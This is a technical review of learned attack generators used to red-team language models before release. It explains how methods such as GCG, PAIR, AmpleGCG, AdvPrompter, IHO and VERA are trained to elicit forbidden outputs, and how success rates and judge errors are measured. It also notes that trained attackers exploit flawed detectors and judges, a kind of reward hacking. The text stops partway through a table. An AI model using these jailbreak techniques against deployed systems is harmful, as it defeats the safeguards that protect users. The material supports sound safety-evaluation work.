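# Learned adversarial attackers in pre-deployment safety testing: strength, coverage and missed failures

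## What learned attackers are and how safety testers use them

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, usually before its release, to find out where it fails. An attack on a large language model is normally text, such as a question, a whole conversation, or a document left where the model will read it, worded to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. Human testers wrote most of these attacks at first, and many still write them. But human work is expensive, which limits the number and variety of attacks a team can try, so developers now give part of the job to other language models.

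A learned attacker is a model whose weights have been trained, using some form of reward, to produce inputs that make a target model fail. Once trained, it can write a new attack about as quickly as a language model writes any other short text, without a new search for each request, so running it at scale takes little compute. When it finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret, because the target may be safe or the attacker may just be bad at finding failures.

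### The test set-up

A test needs a target, which is the model or complete system (filters included) that the developer wants to release, and a list of specific behaviours that the target must not show. An attacker writes inputs meant to produce those behaviours, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which of the target's responses count as failures. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process from the perspective of a company that wants to anticipate threats to its product and add safeguards before production. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the system, repair and retest it, or hold it back.

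The list of behaviours an attacker is meant to elicit needs more care than it usually gets. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that most earlier work on automated red teaming described these behaviours only as undesirable. An attacker that learns from a general content-safety classifier might elicit only profanity, even though the classifier recognises many other harms, and one overall score would hide this. They address the problem by writing down each goal and reporting its success rate separately.

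That figure, the attack success rate (ASR), can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt succeeds within a stated number of tries. An attacker that succeeds on 2 of 100 tries for every behaviour has an ASR of 2% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

Automated judges sometimes flag harmless responses and sometimes miss harmful ones. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared six automated judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time; it flagged 16% of the harmless responses and missed 7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, an open-source safety model, flagged only 7% of the harmless responses but missed 47% of the harmful ones. They still used Llama Guard in their experiments,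 partly because they did not want to count benign responses as successful attacks. That choice is sensible for ranking attackers, but missed failures matter more in a release test because they make the model look safer than it is.

Some testers now automate this process further. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, picks attack methods from a catalogue, runs them, and passes the responses to a language model for scoring. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 goals, in roughly three hours, with an 85% success rate. An agent that chooses among known methods need not be a learned attacker, but it has similar problems. Some of its findings may be scoring errors, and the model behind it sometimes refuses to write attacks about sensitive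 subjects, which leaves gaps in the test.

### One pass, many samples, and revision

"Automated red teaming" covers procedures that differ in one important respect, namely whether the attacker sees the target's responses while it works.

In one-pass generation, the attacker receives a description of the behaviour and writes an attack without interacting with the target. The tester then submits the finished text to the target.

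"One pass" here means that the attacker gets no information from the target while generating a prompt, however much internal computation it does. A diffusion language model, for example, can start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) fix the response they want from a target and let the diffusion model fill in a prompt that would plausibly come before it. This takes many internal steps, but the target plays no part in any of them, so it is one-pass generation.

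Their diffusion model was off the shelf and had not been trained to attack. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) adds that training. Over repeated cycles, candidate prompts go to a target, a judge scores the responses, and the scores are used to update the attacker's weights. The trained attacker fills in 32 tokens over 32 steps. It uses a target's responses only during training, so its generation afterwards is still one-pass. It would no longer be one-pass if the tester let the target's responses steer the text as it formed. According to *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026), this is possible with diffusion models and can raise the success rate, but it takes a lot of computation.

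Testers rarely stop at one attack per behaviour. They can draw hundreds from the same fixed generator and count the behaviour as broken if any of them works. This is repeated sampling, and because no attempt learns from the one before it, each attack is still a one-pass product. Lüdke and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a single sample succeeds with probability α, and the samples are independent, then

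P(at least one success in N samples) = 1 − (1 − α)^N.

If α is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 63% with 100 samples and more than 99% with 500. So a generator that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can be a strong attacker when sampled many times. But if α is one in 100,000, the chance of finding anything in 500 samples is only 0.5%. If the generator never writes the kind of attack that works, α is zero and no number of samples helps.

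A trained attacker can also revise its attacks, reading the target's response to each one before writing the next. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe an attacker that OpenAI trained to work this way in *GPT-Red* (2026). They also had an attacker with frozen weights, which had instructions but no training for the task, try to make a target break higher-priority instructions such as those in its system prompt. For the same number of queries to the target, attempts made in sequence succeeded more often than independent ones, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Since the attacker's weights never changed, the gain must come from reading the responses.

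A report that an attacker "found nothing in 500 attempts" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether the attempts were independent samples or successive revisions. Those are different tests, even if the same model wrote every attempt.

### Iterative search

Researchers usually compare learned attackers with iterative search, which works on one behaviour at a time and improves the attack step by step using the target's responses or gradients.

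*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a forbidden request and adjusts the string until the target is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The algorithm minimises −log p(y* | x), where x is the whole input and y* is an opening that agrees to the request. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token in the string, tries a random batch of single-token swaps from that shortlist, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. Computing the gradient requires the target's weights, which an outside tester of a commercial model does not have. GCG also needs many queries, about 256,000 per behaviour in the comparison by Chao and colleagues (500 steps with 512 candidates each).

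Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), developed by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to search for attack prompts and needs only the target's responses. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attack failed, the attacker receives the prompt, response and score, assesses the attempt and writes another prompt. The target doesn't see earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, so they used at most 90 queries per behaviour.

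PAIR prompts a general-purpose language model with written instructions to produce its attacks. It isn't a learned attacker, because the model's weights are never updated and the search starts from scratch for each new behaviour. A learned attacker uses what it learned from earlier behaviours when it attacks the next one, whether or not it also revises its attempts.

GCG blurs this distinction somewhat. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single string against many requests and several models at once, then reused it on systems whose internals they couldn't access. One might think of that string as a generator that takes almost no computation to reuse but has only one output.

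### Early history, 2017–2022

Learned attackers were first built to fool image classifiers. Researchers already knew that small changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, but the most powerful methods for finding those changes ran a separate optimisation for each image. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a neural network to make the changes directly. Given an image, it produced a slightly altered version that the target classifier would assign to a chosen wrong class. Training required access to the target, but the trained network could process any new image without querying the target or computing another gradient.

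The same work also found that much of what an attacking network learned about fooling one classifier did not work on others, a limit that still matters. In tests on handwritten digits, one such network made the classifier it had trained against output the chosen label 82.5% of the time, but succeeded between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time against four other classifiers of the same digits.

A year later, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) presented AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adding a second network to keep the altered images looking natural. They reported that the trained generator produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, while an optimisation-based method took more than three hours. They acknowledge that this timing excludes training the generator. The time saved was much smaller against a crude one-step gradient method, which took only 0.06 seconds.

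The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reported that Baluja and Fischer's networks produced more diverse attacks than other methods, but that these attacks transferred fairly poorly between targets. When researchers applied the idea to language, the attacks were less reliably diverse.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) made that move in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the test questions. A smaller classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. They first prompted the attacker without further training, and 3.7% of the half a million questions it generated drew offensive replies, a total of 18,444 failures. They then used those failures to train stronger attackers, ending with reinforcement learning that rewarded the attacker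 according to how offensive the replies were.

### Strength and coverage

The strongest of these trained attackers drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of the untrained one. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it was repeating variations of one line of questioning that worked. The untrained attacker asked about a much wider range of topics.

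An attacker's strength is how often it makes the target show a given behaviour within a budget of queries or computation. Its coverage is the share of the target's distinct failures that it finds within its budget. Counting distinct failures requires grouping them, either by behaviour or by kind of attack. Attacks are of the same kind if they rely on the same strategy, even if they are worded differently.

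A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a target is tested for ten behaviours and, unknown to the testers, ten kinds of attack work on it. Two attackers each get 100 attempts per behaviour.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts per 100, on average | 90 | 5 |
| Behaviours broken, out of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Kinds of attack found, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |

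Attacker A is much stronger than attacker B. Which one has better coverage depends on how failures are grouped, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows the grouping. A covers 100% against B's 60% when failures are grouped by behaviour, but 10% against B's 80% when they are grouped by kind of attack.

Suppose the developer blocks A's one trick and tests again with A. Its success rate drops to zero, which looks excellent, but nine other kinds of attack still work. B had already found at least seven of them. B was the more useful attacker from the start for a developer who wants a list of flaws to fix, yet a ranking by success rate would have put it last.

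Real targets do not come with a known total of ten, which makes coverage much harder to measure than strength. Researchers have mostly measured the variety of the attack texts instead. For example, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) scores the share of toxic responses and the diversity of the test cases separately. Separate scores are better than a single one, but a text-diversity score does not directly count strategies, so it could rate a hundred differently worded versions of A's trick as diverse even though they are all one kind of attack.

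### Why a success proves more than a miss

If an attacker produces an input and the target responds with the forbidden behaviour, the failure exists, even if the attacker is generally weak or found the input by luck. Anyone can inspect the input and the response.

Inspection is necessary, though, because an automated judge can count a failed attack as a success. The human evaluation in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* found that automated judges can overestimate the success rate by up to 213%. An attacker that learns from a judge's scores is rewarded for finding responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful.

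A miss is reassuring only if the target really resisted. The attacker may instead never write the kind of attack that works, or may write it so rarely that the budget runs out first. The judge may also have overlooked a real failure. When a whole test finds no failures, the dangerous behaviour may never have been on the list of behaviours to test. All these cases produce the same result, so a poor attacker will make any target look robust.

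A confirmed failure gives the developer something to repair or a reason to delay release. The decision to release rests mostly on attacks that did not work, so it depends as much on the quality of the attacker as on that of the target. The strength of that evidence is partly a statistical question and depends on how likely the test was to find a failure if one existed. Perez and colleagues wrote that if no test case elicits harmful behaviour, the tester has evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". People who attack the system after release may use inputs from outside that distribution.

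## How an attack generator is trained

Most ways of training an attacker address the same optimisation problem. They look for weights that make the judge's score as high as possible on average, across all the behaviours on the list. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* states the problem as

maximise over θ: (1/|B|) Σ_b E[h(b, y)], where x ~ A_θ(· | b) and y ~ M(· | x).

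B is the list of behaviours, |B| is the number of behaviours on it, and b is one of them. A_θ is the attacker with weights θ, and x is an attack it writes when given b. M is the target, and y is its response to x. The judge h scores that response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from", since the attacker's and target's outputs can vary between runs, and E is the average over those draws.

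This formula doesn't reward variety, so attacker A in the earlier made-up example, which has one reliable trick, scores far higher than attacker B. The formula also rewards success per attempt, although a tester who plans to draw 500 attacks for each behaviour needs only one to work.

Developers usually train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each weight would change the score. That calculation doesn't work for an attack generator, because the generator and the target both choose discrete words, and a filter may replace the response. The main training methods work around this in different ways.

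| Approach | Training data | Needed from the target | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a search | Attacks that a search has already found | Gradients, if the search uses them | Resemblance to those attacks |
| Alternating search and fitting | Requests, each with the opening of a compliant answer | Probabilities of specified words | Attacks that make the compliant opening likely |
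| Reinforcement learning | Behaviours, often with some example attacks | Responses | High judge scores |
| Repeated preference optimisation | Behaviours | Responses | Attacks that outscore others on the same behaviour |
| Matching a distribution | One behaviour or many | Responses | Writing each attack about as often as its score warrants |

### Copying what a search has found

AmpleGCG, which Liao and Sun introduced in 2024, learns from GCG, the gradient-based search described earlier. A GCG run tries a great many strings, and some of those it discards along the way also work. Liao and Sun therefore collect the successful strings from the whole run, instead of keeping only the one with the lowest loss, and fine-tune a language model to write such a string when it reads a request. The loss is the ordinary one for language models,

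−Σ log A_θ(x | b), summed over the collected pairs of request and attack,

which is low when the model gives high probability to the attacks that GCG found.

Collecting the training data requires access to a target model, but fine-tuning the generator on that data does not. GCG needs gradients, so the examples must come from open-weight models. The finished generator gets no feedback from the system a tester uses it on.

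A model trained this way can write strings that GCG never produced. But the loss doesn't reward strategies that are missing from its training examples, so the model has the same gaps as the search. For example, GCG's strings are mostly gibberish. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) measured their perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Against the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG's strings had a perplexity of about 91,000, compared with 12 for the paper's own readable attacks. A filter that blocks improbable text would therefore stop GCG's strings and most of what a model trained on them writes.

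A generator that learns by copying the successful attacks from a search has nothing to learn from if the search finds none. *All you need to break LLMs* compared GCG, a search method, with AmpleGCG, a generator trained on GCG's results, on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts a response when the model's internal activity looks harmful. Under the paper's strict scoring threshold, neither method elicited any of the harmful behaviours. AmpleGCG had not been trained on that model, so the result illustrates the problem but is not a clean test of it.

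### Alternating search and fitting

AdvPrompter also learns from a search, but its search draws on the attacker's own suggestions, so the search improves as the attacker does. The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads a forbidden request and writes a short suffix to append to it. Training alternates between improving suffixes and fine-tuning the attacker on them.

To improve a suffix, the search builds it one token at a time. The attacker proposes 48 candidates for the next token, and the search checks what each would do to the loss

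L(b, s) = −Σ_t (1/t) log M(y*_t | b, s, y*_<t) − λ log p₀(s | b).

Here b is the request, s is the suffix so far, and y* is an opening that agrees to the request, as in GCG, with y*_t as its t-th token. The first term is low when the target is likely to begin its answer with y*. The factor 1/t puts most of the weight on the first few tokens, which strongly influence the rest of the answer. The second term keeps the suffix readable by scoring it with an ordinary language model, p₀, and λ sets the weight of that term. The search keeps several partial suffixes at each step, because always taking the best next token often led to a worse suffix overall. It also penalizes suffixes to which the attacker assigns low probability, so that the attacker can learn to generate the ones it finds.

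Paulus and colleagues then fine-tune the attacker on the improved suffixes, which they draw from a store, favouring successful ones with a low loss. The search then starts again with better proposals. Early in training, the search produced worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a slower gradient-based search for readable attacks. Later, the same search procedure matched or beat AutoDAN.

The attacker was fitted to finished suffixes because gradient training through text it is still generating would be unstable, since a change to an early token alters the context for every later one. With a finished suffix, the attacker can learn to predict each token separately, given the correct tokens before it.

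The search needs no gradients from the target, only the probabilities it assigns to the words of y*. A service that returns only text doesn't provide those, so for closed models Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker against an open model and then used it on them. The loss also covers only the opening of the answer. They found a case in which the suffix changed the meaning of the request, so the target gave a friendly, harmless answer that their keyword check counted as a successful attack.

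Unlike AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter can improve on its own examples, but its search tries only tokens that the attacker proposes. If an effective attack starts with tokens to which the attacker assigns very low probability, the search will probably never reach it.

### Reinforcement learning on judge scores

Reinforcement learning needs neither a search nor a model answer. It makes an attack more likely the higher the judge scores the target's response to it. This works because of a mathematical identity:

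∇_θ E[h(b, y)] = E[h(b, y) ∇_θ log A_θ(x | b)].

The left side is the direction to move the weights to raise the average score fastest. A developer can estimate the right side from samples. Moving the weights along ∇_θ log A_θ(x | b) makes the attack x more likely, and the score determines how far to move. The formula contains no derivative of the target or the judge, so the method works on any system that returns a response, including one with filters.

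Perez and colleagues trained their strongest attackers with a version of this method. Jailbreak-R1, which Guo and colleagues released in 2025, adds two stages before it. They first fine-tune a language model on existing jailbreaks so that it can write attacks. They then reward it for attacks that differ from one another and stay on the requested subject. After these two stages, they introduce rewards for success in steps. A developer needs example attacks and several rounds of training for this preparation.

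Padmakumar and colleagues start from a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters and prepare it for the task through its instructions. A much larger model turns a plain description of each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the responses. Combining these gives 36,220 training prompts. The attacker's reward is −0.2 for output that contains no usable attack, 0 for a usable attack that fails, and 1 for one that succeeds. The researchers update the attacker's weights with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each attack's reward with those of other attacks written from the same prompt.

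The rubrics had an unplanned advantage. In early experiments, the attacker was trained on a single goal with a programmatic detector as the reward, and it tended to write simpler attacks and to exploit the detector. With many goals and a separate rubric for each, the researchers found no significant examples of this. Results on the trained goals were best after three passes through the training data, but success on some unfamiliar goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker was starting to specialise in the goals it had seen.

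The identity holds only for attacks drawn from the current attacker, so strictly speaking the developer has to generate new attacks and query the target again after each update. These queries cost money if the target is a paid service, and they slow training if the target takes a long time to respond.

### Preferring better attacks to worse ones

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), the method used to train the diffusion attacker from the previous section, gets more use out of each query. It collects a large batch of scored attacks and trains many times on comparisons between them before collecting more.

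A cycle begins with the current attacker writing 15,360 attacks on 60 training behaviours, or about 256 for each. Once the judge has scored the responses, IHO takes roughly the top 3% of attacks for each behaviour, discards any that scored below 0.35, and pairs the rest with the lowest-scoring attacks on the same behaviour. That leaves about eight pairs per behaviour at most. The attacker then trains on the pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the loss

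L(θ) = −E[log σ(β [log(A_θ(x⁺ | b) / A₀(x⁺ | b)) − log(A_θ(x⁻ | b) / A₀(x⁻ | b))])].

The preferred attack is x⁺ and the rejected one is x⁻. A₀ is a frozen copy of the attacker from before any training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each ratio compares an attack's probability under the current attacker with its probability under A₀. The loss falls as the ratio for x⁺ rises relative to the ratio for x⁻, and β controls how strongly the attacker is kept close to A₀.

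A diffusion model doesn't generate text from left to right, so computing these likelihoods takes an extra step. IHO hides some tokens in an attack and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to them.

Training within a cycle stops when the average score of newly sampled attacks no longer rises. The improved attacker then generates a fresh batch, and the next cycle begins. The six cycles use about 1,500 target queries per training behaviour, not counting the attacks sampled to decide when to stop.

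Once IHO has formed a pair, the scores have no further effect. IHO treats a preferred attack that scored 0.4 the same as one that scored 0.9, so it matters a lot which attacks count as preferred. In the developers' tests, performance peaked when about 2% of attacks qualified and declined above 5%.

Part of the gain in score from the first cycle may come from the diffusion model learning to write coherent sentences rather than learning to attack. The model starts with no training in conversation, and in their data the rejected attacks are often empty or gibberish, while the preferred ones are mostly coherent.

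### Learning a distribution of attacks

If one attack scores even slightly higher than every other, the best solution to the problem at the start of this section is to write only that attack. An alternative is to train the attacker to match a distribution in which better attacks are more common but weaker ones still appear.

Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, do this by treating attack generation as Bayesian inference. They ask which prompts are likely, given that the target has produced a harmful response y*. By Bayes' rule,

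P(x | y*) ∝ P(y* | x) P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the attacker would write x before training, and P(y* | x) is the probability that x leads to a harmful response. Calculating the second of these would require a complete list of harmful responses and the target's probabilities for them, so they use the judge's score instead. They then train the attacker, with distribution q(x), to maximise

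E_q[log P(y* | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)].

The first term favours attacks that work, and the second favours text that the untrained model would plausibly write. The third lowers the value of attacks that the attacker already writes very often, which pushes the attacker towards different ones. The attacker trains on its own samples, and the updates use the same identity as reinforcement learning, with this whole expression in place of the judge's score.

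A small example shows why this should protect rare successes. Suppose that, before training, an attacker writes one kind of attack, A, 9% of the time and another, B, 1% of the time. A scores 0.9, B scores 0.6, and everything else scores 0. An attacker that maximises the average score ends up writing only A. Under Bayes' rule, A gets a weight of 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 and B gets 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, so B rises from 1% to about 7% of the attacks. A tester who draws 100 attacks will almost certainly see it.

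The contrast with reinforcement learning is less sharp in practice, because developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution then weights each attack by P(x) exp(h/β), where β is the penalty's strength. This is also a distribution, but a more lopsided one when β is small. With β at 0.1, B would make up about 0.5% of the attacks in the example. A stronger penalty would preserve more of B, but also more of the attacks that never work.

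Lee and colleagues (2024) train their attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. For an attack x with reward R(x), the loss is

(log Z + log A_θ(x) − log R(x))².

Z is a constant that the model learns along with its weights. If the loss is zero for every attack, the attacker generates attack x with probability A_θ(x) = R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the reward, so an attack with half the reward of another appears half as often. The reward combines a judge's score with how natural the prompt is. The last stage fine-tunes a fresh copy of the attacker on the attacks that scored well. This copy learns by imitation, and the GFlowNet is used to find the attacks it imitates.

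These guarantees apply to a perfectly trained attacker. VERA learns only from attacks that the current attacker writes, so if the attacker stops writing B early in training, no later sample will show that B is missing. By contrast, a developer can compute the GFlowNet loss for any attack, including a stored one, so a rare success can be reused in later training as long as it has turned up once.

VERA's training also stops before the attacker gets close to its ideal distribution. Lochab and colleagues train a separate attacker for each behaviour and stop as soon as one attack succeeds, because they found that further optimisation made the attacker degenerate. If the first batch contains a successful attack, their published algorithm returns that attack without updating the weights. Some of the variety in VERA's attacks may therefore come from the model it started with. Because each attacker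 is trained for one behaviour, a tester who adds a behaviour to the list has to train another attacker.

### Behaviours that give no signal

Methods that learn from judge scores need the attacker to find a useful attack by chance first. If every early attack on a behaviour scores zero, the right-hand side of the reinforcement learning identity is zero for that behaviour. IHO forms no pairs because no attack reaches 0.35. The attacker of Padmakumar and colleagues can still learn to format its output, since badly formatted output scores −0.2 instead of 0, but it learns nothing about which attacks would succeed. In VERA and the GFlowNet method, when all scores are equal, the only remaining training signal favours natural text, so the attacker can do no better than write what an ordinary language model would.

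How often this happens depends on how rare the useful attacks are. Suppose one attack in 1,000 on some behaviour would score high enough for IHO to learn from it. The chance that none of the 256 attacks in a cycle scores that high is 0.999^256, or about 77%. If the attacker makes no progress on that behaviour, the chance that this happens in all six cycles is about 21%. With one useful attack in 100,000, the six-cycle chance is above 98%.

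IHO trains a single attacker on all 60 behaviours, so a strategy it learns on an easy behaviour may also work on one that gave no training signal of its own. VERA trains separate attackers, which don't have this benefit. Sharing an attacker doesn't help with a behaviour that can be elicited only by a strategy that works on none of the others.

An attack generator has fewer good attacks to learn from when its target is well defended. IHO's developers took a pool of 2,048 attacks from the untrained generator and counted how many of ten behaviours had enough good attacks to build a small set of preferred examples. With a minimum score of 0.5, all ten behaviours qualified on the weakly defended Qwen-2.5-7B, but only five did on the model with circuit breakers. With a minimum of 0.7, five qualified on Qwen and one on the model with circuit breakers.

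Paulus and colleagues may have met the same problem when they tried reinforcement learning in place of their alternating method. It worked on a single request, but the success rate did not improve when they trained on the full set. They suggest that successful suffixes were too rare and that there were too many tokens, about 32,000, to choose from at each step. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because they rewarded the probability of a compliant opening, which varies even among failed attacks.

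One remedy is a judge that gives partial credit. IHO's developers chose a continuous score because an attacker can't learn from yes-or-no verdicts until it has already broken a behaviour. With partial credit, it can build on an attack that gets a vague but somewhat harmful answer to find one that gets a detailed answer. Partial credit can also steer the attacker towards less useful attacks. When the developers applied IHO's training to the attacker model from PAIR, its average score against circuit breakers on the training behaviours rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but it broke fewer behaviours at the strict threshold of 0.8. They suspect it had learned to request milder content, which the target would provide more often.

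Another remedy is to start on a weaker target. Paulus and colleagues first fitted an attacker to suffixes that their search had found against Vicuna-13B, then trained it against the much more resistant Llama-2-7B. Given ten tries per request, this attacker succeeded on 46% of new requests, compared with 8% for one trained on Llama-2 from the start. The same initial fitting made no real difference on Vicuna-7B, where direct training already had plenty of successes to learn from. IHO's developers saw a smaller effect on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an API, where an attacker trained on an open model did slightly better than one trained on GLM itself. They also attributed this to more frequent rewards during training.

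This head start helps only if some attacks that work on the weak target also work on the strong one. They often don't. For example, attackers that IHO trained on weakly defended models were ineffective against much more robust ones. The disguises that Padmakumar and colleagues suggest to their attacker are similarly limited, because they include only what another language model generated.

A success rate of zero can also come from a mistake in the set-up. For some of the unfamiliar goals in their tests, Padmakumar and colleagues found that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded. The automatically written prompts had drifted, so the attacker was pursuing a different goal from the one the detector was checking for.

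A tester can use the training log to tell some of these cases apart, because it records whether training ever yielded a useful example for a given behaviour. If the attacker had hundreds of preferred attacks to learn from and still fails on a new target, the failure is some evidence about that target. An attacker that had none was effectively never trained on that behaviour, so its failure adds little to what the untrained model had already shown.

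## Attack strength compared with iterative search

Testers can use their budget to train an attacker or to run a separate search for each behaviour. On several well-defended open models, the strongest trained attacker elicited far more behaviours than the searches its developers ran for comparison. But the budget in that comparison excluded training, and it gave searches that rely on the target's responses little chance to learn from them. The measured advantage also depends on how researchers count successes and which judge they use.

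### Counting successes

A tester who has drawn a large sample of attacks can estimate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts without running another test. Suppose an attacker writes m attacks on one behaviour and k of them succeed. If the tester picks n of the m at random, the chance that at least one is a success is

1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. The fraction is the chance that all n picks are failures. With 2 successes in 512 attacks and n = 100, it equals (412 × 411) / (512 × 511), or about 0.65, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.35. For a single attempt it is 0.4%, and for 256 attempts it is 75%.

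The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − α)^N, gives 0.32 if α is estimated as 2/512. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* shows that using an estimate of α in this formula gives results that are too low on average. The true α is unknown, and overestimating it raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The tester should apply the formula to each behaviour separately and then average the results. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time on one behaviour and never on nine others. Applying the formula to its pooled success rate of 5% would give a 99% chance of breaking any given behaviour in 100 attempts, but the attacker would break only one of the ten behaviours, however many attempts it made.

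The formula suits repeated sampling from a fixed generator, where the order of attempts makes no difference. In a search, later attacks build on earlier ones, so a random 100 of 512 attempts would include attacks that depended on attempts outside the sample. The tester should instead report what the search had found by its 100th query.

When a target samples its responses, the same attack can fail once and work the next time. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and tried each one 50 times on a GPT-4o target. Many attacks had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. A single trial can't reliably distinguish an attack that works 2% of the time from one that never works. The researchers then showed a language model pairs of similar attacks with different success rates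 and asked it to improve the attack generator's instructions. This helped more than using pairs labelled by a single trial. But with a fixed number of trials, repeating attacks means testing fewer different ones.

Freenor and colleagues build on work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who warned that comparing success rates across different settings can mislead. The judge's threshold alone can change a result substantially. IHO's developers ran GCG on a model with latent adversarial training, a defence that fine-tunes a model to resist attacks on its internal activity. The same attacks succeeded on 47% of the held-out behaviours at a threshold of 0.5, but on 10% at 0.8. A comparison is only reliable if both attackers faced the same behaviours and the same target, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for counting a success.

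### Errors by the judge

False alarms inflate the measured success rate more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attacker that never succeeds will still appear to break a behaviour within 512 attempts about 40% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags one in 100, the attacker will appear to break nearly every behaviour.

Best-of-N sampling sends randomly altered versions of a request, with scrambled words and changed capitals, until one works. *All you need to break LLMs* cites Schwinn and colleagues (2026), who found that methods like this, which rely on many attempts, disproportionately exploit a judge's false alarms. They also found that standard judges fall to near-random accuracy on the unusual text that attacks and defended models produce. Raising the judge's score threshold reduces false alarms, which is why IHO's developers count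 only scores above 0.8.

They also checked the judge by hand. One of the developers labelled up to 100 flagged responses for each pairing of attacker and target, without knowing which pairing a response came from. Let p̂ be the share of flagged responses that the labeller also found harmful, and K_b the number of flagged responses for behaviour b. The corrected success rate is

(1/|B|) Σ_b [1 − (1 − p̂)^K_b].

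If p̂ is 0.5, a behaviour with one flagged response counts as half a success, and a behaviour with five counts as 0.97.

The 213% overestimate comes from a single pairing, the untrained diffusion attacker against the model with circuit breakers. The judge had flagged only 65 responses, so the labeller checked them all. After this check, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%, which would be 22 and 7 behaviours out of 60. This was the worst case, and the corrections were smaller on less robust targets. The trained attacker still had a much higher success rate than the untrained one after correction.

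The formula treats the judge's errors as independent and equally common for every behaviour. If the judge makes the same mistake on all five flagged responses, that behaviour should count as zero instead of 0.97.

The labeller saw only flagged responses, so the correction can't restore successes that the judge missed. These misses hide rare failures much more than common ones. If a judge misses half of all harmful responses, the chance that it misses all ten successes of an attack is about one in 1,000. But if only one attack in 512 succeeds, the judge has an even chance of missing it.

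### The amortization gap

Paulus and colleagues describe AdvPrompter as a case of amortized optimization, in which one round of training replaces a separate search for each problem (reviewed in Amos, 2023). Because the same weights generate attacks for every behaviour, the attack for a particular behaviour may be weaker than the best one possible. Cremer and colleagues (2018) called the corresponding shortfall in variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, the amortization gap.

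Let J(b, x) be the average judge score of the target's responses to attack x on behaviour b. The gap for that behaviour is

G(b) = max_x J(b, x) − E[J(b, x)], where x ~ A_θ(· | b) in the second term.

This can't be negative, because no generator can beat the best possible attack. But nobody knows the best possible attack on a language model, so researchers put the best one that a search has found in its place. They then measure

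J(b, x_search) − E[J(b, x)] = G(b) − [max_x J(b, x) − J(b, x_search)].

The term in square brackets is the search's own shortfall. If it is larger than the amortization gap, the generator wins.

Suppose the best possible attack on a behaviour scores 0.9. A generator writes an attack that good 5% of the time and otherwise scores zero, while a search finds an attack that scores 0.6. On a single attempt, the generator averages 0.045, far below the search. With 100 attempts, its best attack averages 0.89, well above the search. A trained generator can produce many attacks in the time a search takes to produce one, so a fair comparison has to account for this difference in speed.

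Searches can fall well short of the optimum for several reasons. A gradient describes only very small changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of replacing one discrete token with another. This helps explain how AdvPrompter's gradient-free search could match AutoDAN. GCG also optimises only the opening of the answer, and what follows a compliant opening may be harmless. Finally, most searches start from scratch on each behaviour.

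In AdvPrompter's results, the gap appears on easy targets and reverses on a hard one. The table gives success rates on training requests, with a keyword check counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success. GCG ran a separate search for each request.

| Target | AdvPrompter, one attempt | AdvPrompter, ten attempts | GCG, one attack per request |
|---|---|---|---|
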